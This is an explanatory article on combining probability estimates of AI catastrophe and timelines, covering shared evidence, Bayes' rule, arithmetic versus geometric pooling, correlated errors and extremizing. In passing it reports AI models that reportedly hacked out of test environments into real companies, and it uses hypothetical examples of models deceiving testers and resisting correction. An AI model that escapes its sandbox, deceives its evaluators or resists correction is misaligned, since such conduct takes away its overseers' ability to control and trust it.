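# Combining AI risk and timeline estimates from insiders and outsiders who share evidence

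## Why does it matter whether people who estimate AI risk share their evidence?

Forecast aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. It applies to elections and wars, and also to the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe and the date by which AI will match human ability. Many people have published widely differing estimates of both. Anyone combining these estimates has to account for shared evidence. Two people who reach the same figure should move a listener further if they relied on different facts than if they relied on the same ones, but the listener can't tell which from the figures alone.

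Newspaper readers faced this question in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, both leading AI companies, resigned and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed replies from two colleagues who were staying. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment science), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that more senior employees tend to worry more. Three weeks later a Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety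 risk*, quoted Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high".

These statements may largely repeat the same evidence. Coxon was mostly describing what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger is one of those colleagues, so their statements almost inevitably overlap. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks pointed to AI models that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, which anyone could have read about. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, also backed the warning. Chivers (2026) noted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano had written an influential safety paper in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.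 The number is not new either. Nolan cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

Nanda, however, works for a competitor and presumably sees systems that Hubinger does not. The number of people who share a view does not show how much independent evidence supports it. In July 2026, employees across the leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) put the signatures above 1,100 and Nolan put them above 1,300, but it would be odd to treat them as a thousand independent findings.

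To be combined, the estimates must also be for the same event by the same deadline. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, while Nanda's, as Reuters reported it, has no deadline. Amodei's earlier figure of 25%, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set beside Hubinger's, was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction.

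### Odds and evidence

A probability here is a degree of belief, since nobody can count how often civilisations survive building superhuman AI. Someone who says 10% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

Evidence is easier to handle in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is about −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50%, and positive above 50%.

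Two further quantities describe what a piece of evidence does. The starting probability, also called the prior, is the probability before the evidence at issue counts. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose that an internal memo describes a model that deceived its testers. Suppose also that a company would come across such behaviour in 60% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and in 20% of the worlds that do not. The memo then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives

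new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone who starts at 10% and reads the memo goes from odds of 1/9 to 1/3, or a probability of 25%. Multiplying the odds by 3 is the same as adding 1.1 to the log-odds: −2.2 + 1.1 = −1.1.

### Two insiders who both say 25%

Suppose two insiders, people with access to an AI company's non-public evidence, both start at 10% and both report 25%. Each must then have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

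If they read the same memo, the second report adds nothing to the first. A listener who also starts at 10% and trusts them both should stop at 25%. If their evidence is independent, both ratios count:

1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1.

Odds of 1 are a probability of 50%. So the same two reports can support either 25% or 50%, depending on whether the two people share their evidence, which neither report mentions. Averaging the reports gives 25% in both cases, because an average can't be higher than the highest figure in it.

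A listener can also err in the other direction. Someone who has heard that independent evidence multiplies might multiply the two reported odds directly, 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and arrive back at 10%. But each report already includes the starting odds of 1/9, so the product counts them twice. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives the general rule in log-odds, which for independent evidence is to add the reports and subtract the surplus copy of the starting log-odds. Here that is −1.1 − 1.1 + 2.2 = 0, or 50% again.

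Two insiders' evidence is independent only if, once we know whether the catastrophe happens, learning what one insider saw doesn't help us predict what the other saw. Separate observations often fail this test, as two coin puzzles show.

In the first puzzle, from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), someone draws a coin from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. A forecaster who sees one flip come up heads should move from 50% to 67%. If two forecasters see different flips, both heads, their evidence is independent in the strict sense. Each flip has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%.

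*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a different coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The experts estimate the chance that tomorrow's flip will be heads. Each again sees one earlier flip come up heads and moves from 50% to 67%. This time the right combined answer is 75%, less than 80%, even though the experts saw different flips. Both flips help predict tomorrow's flip only by indicating the coin's unknown bias, so the second adds less information once the first is known.

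AI evidence probably resembles the second coin more than the first. Suppose Anthropic and DeepMind each find that one of their own models resists correction, and neither knows of the other's finding. These are separate observations of different systems, but both affect the estimate of catastrophe risk largely through the same unknown, which is how hard such systems are to control. Two insiders with only private information could therefore still deserve less than the full 50%.

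*Tell Me Why* (2025) provides a formula for partly shared evidence, which gives each person's evidence less weight the more it correlates with the others'. The result usually falls between those for fully shared and fully independent evidence, but it can fall outside that range because two weak findings can be strong evidence when combined.

The reports themselves don't show how much the evidence behind them overlaps. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a prediction is a single number, so any weight a listener gives it applies to both the shared and the private evidence behind it. A heavy weight counts the shared evidence too much, but reducing the weight counts the private evidence too little. To choose between 25% and 50%, a listener has to know something about how the two insiders reached their estimates.

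### What each group can see

What each group has access to gives a first guess at how much their evidence overlaps. Insiders can see models before release, along with their company's own measurements of them. In 2026, for example, OpenAI told reporters, according to Nolan, that it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. By the end of September it had also said that it was holding back a stronger model. Newspaper readers could learn that these models existed, but not how they behaved in tests.

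An insider at one company is mostly an outsider to the others. Coxon is a partial exception, having worked at two, though what a person saw at a former employer goes out of date quickly. Every insider also reads the public papers and the news, so an insider's estimate always rests partly on public evidence that a listener who reads the same sources has already counted.

Outsiders judge mainly from public evidence, but they differ in how they can use it. Superforecasters proved unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They have no special access to AI companies, so any advantage they have on AI must come from weighing public evidence better. Other experts, such as academics and independent researchers, can follow the technical literature, and some regularly talk to friends inside the companies, so a little private evidence reaches them too.

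The general public sees the least technical evidence of any group and is the most exposed to media coverage. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This figure is a share of people, not a probability, so it cannot go into the formula as it stands. Some of the concern may also come from Coxon's post, which had over 115 million views within about a day. To the extent that it does, adding the poll to Coxon's own statement would count Coxon twice.

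### Why estimates differ

If everyone had the same evidence, there would still be disagreement. It has three main sources, and each calls for a different treatment.

In the two-insider example, the insiders disagree only because they have different information. This kind of disagreement is useful because each person knows something the others could learn from. The task is to combine the evidence each person holds separately and count the evidence they share only once.

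People also start with different probabilities. If someone who starts at 1% instead of 10% reads the memo with a likelihood ratio of 3, their odds go from 1/99 to 3/99, which is a probability of about 3%. Two people can therefore read the same document, agree on what it shows, reason correctly, and end at 25% and 3%. A listener would be wrong to infer from the 3% that this person had seen reassuring evidence, because the memo made them more worried too.

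A risk estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the prior behind it. Hubinger and Nanda gave estimates of roughly 10%. That figure reflects no net evidence if a person started at 10%, but evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 if they started at 1%. Two people who moved from 1% to 10% on independent evidence would have a combined estimate of 55%, while two who started and ended at 10% would stay there even if their evidence was independent. Overlap therefore matters more the further the evidence has moved people, which outsiders can rarely observe.

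Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, made a version of this argument against Hubinger. Gold argued that because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, these numbers are "built mostly from priors and judgment" and have no evidence behind them. Axios similarly observed that inside a company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Gold seems right that the figure isn't based on past frequencies. The claim that it has no evidence behind it is stronger and harder to accept, because models breaking out of their test environments is surely more probable in a world where control fails than in one where it holds. But nobody has shown how much more probable. If the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, then Gold is nearly right in practice, and 10% estimates from many insiders mainly reflect the priors of people in the field.

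The remaining source is error and bias. A person can misread evidence, overlook some of it, or work somewhere that biases their judgment. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued in September 2026 that many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic's, live in an environment that distorts their forecasts. It also put the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. The same essay conceded that these people had been right "again and again" about what AI would be able to do. Selection and incentives may also distort insiders' statements, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left before any of his equity vested.

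Averaging many people's estimates tends to cancel out random errors, but not a bias shared across a whole company. Such a bias is easy to mistake for agreement on the evidence.

Forecasters measure error in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, and lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not.

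Good calibration does not solve the overlap problem. Both insiders in the example can be perfectly calibrated, so that the events they put at 25% happen a quarter of the time, and the right answer when they agree on independent evidence is still 50%. The extinction question itself also provides almost no basis for judging forecasters. If humanity survives the decade, Hubinger's forecast would score about 0.01, but on only one question, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score it. Evidence about whose judgment to trust has to come from questions that resolve sooner, such as how fast AI would improve.

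## What are the simple ways to average probabilities, and how do they differ?

A pooling rule turns several people's probabilities into one. The simplest are averages, and three are common: the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) surveyed decades of work on pooling rules in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* and found none that is universally accepted or best for every purpose. The choice of rule matters more for AI risk than for most subjects because people's estimates are often small and far apart.

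### Three averages of the same four answers

Suppose four people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

The arithmetic mean, also called the linear pool, is the sum of the n probabilities divided by n:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

For this panel it is 26.1% / 4, or about 6.5%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. A panel of four has two middle answers, here 1% and 5%, and the usual convention is to take the point halfway between them, 3%.

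The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The panel's odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19 and 1/4. The fourth root of their product is about 1/52, a probability of 1.9%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer, so this rule is also called logarithmic pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the version for questions with more than two possible outcomes, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

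Each rule has a weighted form for panels whose members deserve different amounts of trust. The weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or positive and add up to 1:

weighted arithmetic mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

weighted geometric mean of odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The weighted median is the first answer, counting up from the lowest, at which the people counted so far hold more than half of the total weight. The table shows how changing one thing about the panel affects the result of each of the three rules.

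| | Original panel | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | Highest answer rises from 20% to 40% | The person at 20% gets double weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.5% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Median | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer, 20%, which contributes 5 of its 6.5 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so dividing the lowest answer by 100 cuts the mean by about two thirds. The median stays the same if the highest answer rises or the lowest falls.

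These differences are largest for rare events. Multiplying everyone's odds by 52 turns the four answers into 5%, 35%, 73% and 93%. They are as far apart in log-odds as before, but the arithmetic mean is now 51%, the median 54% and the geometric mean of odds 50%. Near 50%, equal steps in log-odds are nearly equal steps in probability, so averaging on either scale gives nearly the same result, whereas the step from 1% to 0.1% is large in log-odds but less than one percentage point in probability.

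### Splitting and merging events

One way to choose between the rules is to check which give consistent answers when the question changes. Suppose two people agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% but disagree about the cause. One gives 19% to a loss of control over AI and 1% to deliberate misuse, and the other gives the reverse.

The arithmetic mean is 10% for each cause and 20% for the two together, so we get the same total whether we pool before or after merging the causes. The geometric mean of odds is 4.6% for each cause but 20% for catastrophe as a whole. Rescaling over the three outcomes (loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe) makes the figures consistent, but it lowers the total chance of catastrophe to 9.8%, about half of what both people believe.

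The median can also fail, by giving probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a 2021 forum post, describes three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. The events could be that human-level AI arrives before 2030, in the 2030s, or later if at all. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean is a third for each event, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds is about 32.5% for each, which adds up to about 97%. The median is 25% for each, which adds up to only 75%.

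The arithmetic mean passes this test because the pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event. Philosophers call this property eventwise independence. Elkin and Pettigrew note in *Opinion Pooling* that it is equivalent to marginalization, which means that merging events before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterward. Dietrich and List point out that it also prevents anyone from changing the pooled answer to one question by adding or removing others. They report a theorem that, with more than two outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that have this property and also preserve any opinion everyone shares.

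Some philosophers doubt that the property is desirable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, the man should stop trusting that professor about the residence. A rule that looks at each question separately ignores this information. The same could apply to AI forecasters, whose answers about next year's models may show how far to trust their answers about extinction.

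### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose all four panellists read the memo from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. With the geometric mean of odds, we get the same answer whether we pool their original estimates and then update the result, or let each person update and then pool.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the panellists pool their estimates before or after updating on the memo. Pooling first gives odds of 1/52, which the memo triples to 3/52, a probability of 5.4%. If the panellists update first, their answers become 0.3%, 2.9%, 13.6% and 42.9%, and the geometric mean of those odds is again 3/52. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 6.5%, which the memo raises to 17.3%, while updating first and then averaging gives 14.9%.

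A rule is externally Bayesian if the order of averaging and updating makes no difference, so that from outside the group looks like one person who follows Bayes' rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, describe the practical question as whether a panel should combine its opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment. Dietrich and List warn that if a rule lacks this property, someone could influence the group's answer by choosing when to disclose evidence. A company would raise the final figure from 14.9% to 17.3% by holding back the memo until the panel had averaged its answers.

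The algebra is short. A likelihood ratio L multiplies each person's odds by L, so the weighted geometric mean contains the factor

L^w₁ × L^w₂ × … × L^wₙ = L^(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = L.

The last step works only because the weights add up to 1, a condition that *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) also states. If all four people had a weight of 1, the memo would count four times, as a likelihood ratio of 81 instead of 3. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule that passes. One exception is the median of an odd-sized panel on a yes/no question, which also passes because multiplying everyone's odds by 3 doesn't change who is in the middle.

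The arithmetic mean gives a different answer depending on whether the panellists update before or after averaging, because the evidence also shows how well each of them predicted it. A company would find the memo in 60% of worlds where a catastrophe happens and 20% of the others. The person who said 20% should therefore have given the memo a 28% chance of being found, and the person who said 0.1% should have given it a 20% chance. Updating the pooled 6.5% is the same as averaging the updated answers with more weight on people who gave the memo a higher chance. The person who said 20% gets a weight of 31%, and the person who said 0.1% gets 22%. Updating first and then averaging with equal weights ignores this difference in how well they predicted the memo.

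This can cost a group money. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, imagine a company board that bets according to its average probability. Half of the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, while the other half gives the reverse. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent. A broker charges $20,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a 5/9 chance, so the board accepts.

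Then the anvil factory fails, and the broker charges $18,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability of that is 1/2, so it accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered the mirror image of the second bet and made the same profit.

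Geometric pooling avoids the trap, but the board would then refuse the first bet even though every member considers it a good one. This is because geometric pooling gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2.

### Why no reasonable rule has both properties

Linear and geometric pooling each have a property that the other lacks, according to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). Russell and his co-authors show that any rule with both properties must copy one person's probabilities and ignore everybody else's. They draw on older theorems, many of which Genest and Zidek (1986) had collected in *Combining Probability Distributions*, the classic review of the field.

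The first of the proof's three steps shows that if everyone gives an event zero probability, the pooled probability must also be zero. Learning that the event didn't happen changes nobody's opinion, so if the order of pooling and updating makes no difference, it can't change the pooled opinion either. But it would change the pooled opinion if the pooled probability were above zero.

The mathematician Carl Wagner proved that, for questions with at least three possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that both preserve these zeros and treat each event separately.

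Updating a weighted arithmetic mean on new evidence shifts weight towards whoever gave that evidence a higher probability, as happened with the memo. The weights stay fixed for all possible opinions and evidence only if one person has all the weight from the start.

The conflict arises for AI timelines, which spread probability over many dates, and for risk estimates that distinguish between causes. It doesn't arise for a single yes/no question, which has no separate outcomes to merge, so someone who only wants the chance of extinction by 2036 can use the geometric mean of odds without contradiction.

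### The debate over which mean to use

In 2021, Jaime Sevilla started a debate on forecasting forums by arguing that the geometric mean of odds should be the default. One argument was external Bayesianity, which means that the combined estimate is the same whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after averaging. Another was that the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes between very low probabilities, which matters when insiders have privileged evidence. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10% and an insider with such evidence puts it at 0.1%. An insider estimate of 0.01% would presumably have reflected much stronger evidence of safety. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

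*Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that this sensitivity is dangerous. Log-odds have no lower limit, so one unreliable person can pull the average down as far as they like. If the lowest member of our panel said one in a trillion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.9% to about 0.01%. An answer of zero would make it zero, whatever the other three believed. The arithmetic mean would stay at 6.5% in both cases.

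High outliers cause the opposite problem. One reader of the post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket look well worth buying. Another reader replied with a case where ten people give the same numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate how rarely a random sequence would match, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Here the outlier is right, but no one could tell the two cases apart from the ten estimates alone.

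The post's main argument in favour of the arithmetic mean is that it suits cases where we don't know which forecaster is right. Suppose one of the four panellists has a roughly correct model of AI risk, the other three add nothing useful, and each is equally likely to be the one with the correct model. The chance of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean of their answers, 6.5%. The possibility that the 20% forecaster is right also matters far more for decisions than whether the lowest answer should have been 0.1% or 0.001%.

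One should average people's answers to the question of interest, such as humanity's chance of surviving a century, rather than the yearly risks behind those answers. Suppose two people put the yearly risk of extinction at 10% and 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. The first estimate implies almost no chance of surviving a century and the second implies a 90% chance, so the average is 45%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05%, and a century at that constant risk leaves only a 0.6% chance of survival. This figure is too low because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower estimate more credible, so the averaged risk should fall over time.

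A simulation also supports the geometric mean of odds. Another reader modelled experts who watch the same situation develop but stop at different, unknown times, so that the later ones know everything the earlier ones know and more. Later forecasts tend to be more extreme, and the geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than the arithmetic mean of probabilities does. It beat the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings. The same reader pointed out that on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median and the geometric mean of odds had also consistently done better than the arithmetic mean on single yes/no questions.

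The choice of average also depends on how forecasts are scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) links each scoring rule to a way of pooling forecasts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that the matching method gives the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. For the Brier score, that method is the arithmetic mean. If two experts answer 1% and 20%, reporting 10.5% improves the expected score by 0.009 whether or not the event happens. For the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it is the geometric mean of odds. The difference between 1% and 0.01% can matter a lot under the logarithmic score but has almost no effect on the Brier score.

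Much of the debate therefore depends on why the panellists disagree. The Metaculus results come from questions that resolved soon enough to score, and many people forecast them from similar public evidence. Disagreements about AI extinction probably come more from different starting probabilities and rival models of how AI will develop. That makes the arithmetic mean easier to defend for AI extinction than for an ordinary forecasting question, although its assumptions fit less well when people have already allowed for the chance that their own model is wrong.

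### What every average misses

The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all lie between the lowest and highest answers, whatever the weights. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a case where this seems wrong. A doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's opinion should make the doctor more confident, but any average of the two is below 97%.

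This matters when people hold private evidence, as with the two insiders who both said 25%. Dietrich and List give the example of climate experts who each start much lower and reach 90% on separate evidence, so the group should go above 90%. External Bayesianity also loses its appeal there, because it concerns evidence that everyone receives. For private evidence, they recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Whether the group should go above or below the individual estimates depends on the starting probability. If the two insiders had started at 50% instead of 10%, their independent reports of 25% would support a combined probability of only 10%.

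Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* uses coin flips to measure how much evidence geometric pooling loses. Two people start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias, and each watches 100 different flips. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30, so together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips. Geometric pooling of their beliefs about the bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 flips, which is the right proportion of heads but only half of the evidence.

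The loss can be much larger when the evidence all points the same way. Suppose each of the four people reads a different memo, and the memos are independent, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. Together, the memos should multiply the group's odds by 81. If the group starts at the panel's geometric mean of 1.9%, this raises its probability to 61%. But the panellists' own answers are the same as when they all read one memo, so their geometric mean is still 5.4%. No weighted average could reach 61%, because the highest answer on the panel is 43%.

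## How much more confident should a group be than its members?

Two insiders who both said 25% could support a combined probability of 25% if their evidence overlaps completely, or 50% if it doesn't overlap at all. Most real groups fall between these extremes. With a few assumptions about the evidence, one formula covers the whole range. It uses the log likelihood ratio (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio), which was 1.1 for the memo.

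### Dividing the evidence by its overlap

Suppose N judges start with the same probability of catastrophe, and each sees one signal, a number x that sums up their evidence. Signals average +m in worlds that end in catastrophe and −m in worlds that don't, and they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance v around those averages. A judge's error is the gap between their signal and the average for the world they are in. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

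For a single judge, comparing the heights of the two bell curves at x gives

log likelihood ratio = 2mx / v.

To combine the judges, take the average of their signals. It still centres on +m or −m, but its variance is smaller:

v × [r + (1−r)/N].

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses this expression to explain why large panels disappoint. Errors that the judges don't share average away as the panel grows, but the variance never falls below r × v. Since all the judges here are equally informative and equally correlated, their average signal contains everything that the separate signals reveal about the outcome. Putting its variance in place of v gives

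combined log likelihood ratio = (sum of the individual log likelihood ratios) / [1 + (N−1)r].

If the members' errors are unrelated, the divisor is 1, so their evidence is simply added up. If the errors are identical, the divisor is N, the number of members, so the sum becomes an average and the group knows no more than one member.

The effective number is the number of independent judges whose evidence would equal the group's:

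effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)r].

The group's combined log likelihood ratio is the average member's multiplied by the effective number of independent judges. If the correlation between members' errors, r, is above 0, that number never exceeds 1/r. If the errors of the AI company employees who signed the July letter correlate at 0.5, more than a thousand signatures provide slightly less evidence than two independent judges would.

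Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for sources with normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, likewise showed that a group of dependent experts is worth as much as an equal or smaller number of independent experts. That number can be calculated exactly in some cases but only bounded above and below in others.

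The correlation r measures how strongly one judge's errors predict the other's, not how closely their answers match. Two good judges will often agree because both are right, and a listener shouldn't discount them for that.

### Ten insiders who all move from 10% to 25%

Suppose ten insiders each start at 10% and end at 25%, so each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The table shows what a listener who also started at 10% should conclude.

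| Correlation of errors (r) | Effective number | Combined probability | Limit with unlimited insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| 0 | 10.0 | 99.98% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, for example, the ten log likelihood ratios add up to 11.0. Dividing by 5.5 leaves 2.0, which raises the log-odds from −2.2 to −0.2, a probability of 45%. Recruiting a thousand more insiders would raise that by only five percentage points, whereas learning that r was 0.2 instead of 0.5 would raise it by forty. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined answer is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

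In the last row, combining the estimates of ten people who each consider a catastrophe unlikely gives a probability of 99.98%. A reader should doubt that their evidence is independent before believing that figure. Colleagues usually know roughly what the others think, and an insider who knew that nine colleagues had independently moved from 10% to 25% should also be above 99.9%. If all ten still say 25%, either they are ignoring most of the evidence around them or they think their colleagues' evidence is largely the same as their own.

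The agreement is also suspicious. Suppose 25% is the typical report in worlds heading for catastrophe. In the normal model, independent judges' log-odds would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so roughly a third of the reports should fall below 7% or above 59%. Ten reports of exactly 25% would be a strange coincidence. Correlated errors or insiders copying one another would explain it.

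Separate observations can also share a limit on how far they can move an estimate, as in the example of the coin with an unknown bias. Suppose the insiders' evidence bears only on whether advanced AI is hard to control. They start by giving this a 20% chance, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if AI is hard to control and 2.5% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 10%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the chance that AI is hard to control to 60%, and the risk of catastrophe to 25%. Ten such findings, each from a different experiment, would make it practically certain that AI is hard to control. The risk of catastrophe would still be only 40%, because none of the experiments bears on whether AI that is hard to control would cause a catastrophe.

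Nobody has measured r for the staff of AI companies, but researchers have measured it for panels of AI models that act as judges, where they can check thousands of answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, giving an effective number of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) reported 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for AI judges whose errors remain positively correlated.

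Companies might resemble model families in this respect. If ten insiders' errors correlated at 0.53, as they might within one company, the combined probability would be 43%. At 0.34, it would be 62%. These correlations come from right-or-wrong answers to routine questions, so they don't estimate r for AI risk. But they suggest that asking someone at another company can be more useful than asking another colleague.

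### Information as overlapping sets

A single correlation doesn't show where the overlap comes from. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, by Ville Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar, treats each forecaster's information as a set and overlap as the part two sets share. They call this the partial information framework. In this framework, all forecasters use their information correctly and disagree only because they use different information. Two people who read the same article count as having different information if they rely on different parts of it.

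Their specific model is Gaussian, meaning that it uses normal distributions. It represents all the evidence that bears on an event as a line of length 1, made up of tiny pieces that each count for or against the event. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees part of the line, with total length δ, and knows only the sum X of the pieces on that part. These sums are normally distributed with mean zero and variance δ. The covariance between two forecasters' sums is the length of line they both see, so a statistician can estimate the overlap.

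A forecaster who sees a sum of X knows that the unseen pieces will add a random amount with variance 1−δ. The event happens unless that amount outweighs X in the other direction, so the forecaster reports

p = Φ(X / √(1−δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Someone who sees nothing always says 50%, and someone who sees nearly everything almost always says something close to 0% or 100%.

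One benchmark for combining the forecasts is the oracular aggregator, which is the forecast of someone who has seen all the evidence that any member used. With two forecasters, this person adds X₁ and X₂ and subtracts the sum over the shared part, which would otherwise count twice. A second benchmark, the revealed aggregator, is the best forecast someone can make from the members' forecasts alone. This person knows δ, so they can work back from each forecast to its X, but they have to estimate how much of each X came from the shared part.

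If each of N forecasters uses the same amount of information δ, and each pair shares a proportion λ of it, the revealed aggregator is

p = Φ( γX̄ / √(1−γδ) ), with γ = N / [1 + (N−1)λ],

where X̄ is the average of the forecasters' sums. Here γ is the effective number again, with the shared proportion λ in place of r. The denominator accounts for how much the group knows in total.

Suppose two forecasters each use 30% of the evidence that decides an outcome, and each gives that outcome a 70% chance. If they use the same evidence, their combined forecast should be 70%. If half of each forecaster's evidence is shared, it should be about 77%, and if none is shared, about 92%. In that last case, multiplying their odds, as for evidence that is independent given the outcome, would give only 84%. The 92% is higher because the two forecasters have together seen 60% of the evidence, so less remains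 that could overturn their forecast.

The amount of extremizing a group needs depends on how much the group knows in total and how little its members' knowledge overlaps. As overlap falls from complete to zero, the best rule shifts from averaging to something like voting, where each person's evidence counts in full. Satopää and his co-authors expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to fall when they collaborate, share sources or face a harder problem. Superforecasters working in teams know a lot individually but have usually shared it, so their average already reflects most of what the team knows and needs little adjustment.

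Extremizing also relies on the case being typical. If forecasters know different amounts, the oracular answer is more likely than not to be more extreme than an average taken on the Φ scale. But some combination of forecasts and evidence would make almost any adjustment correct, including one in the opposite direction.

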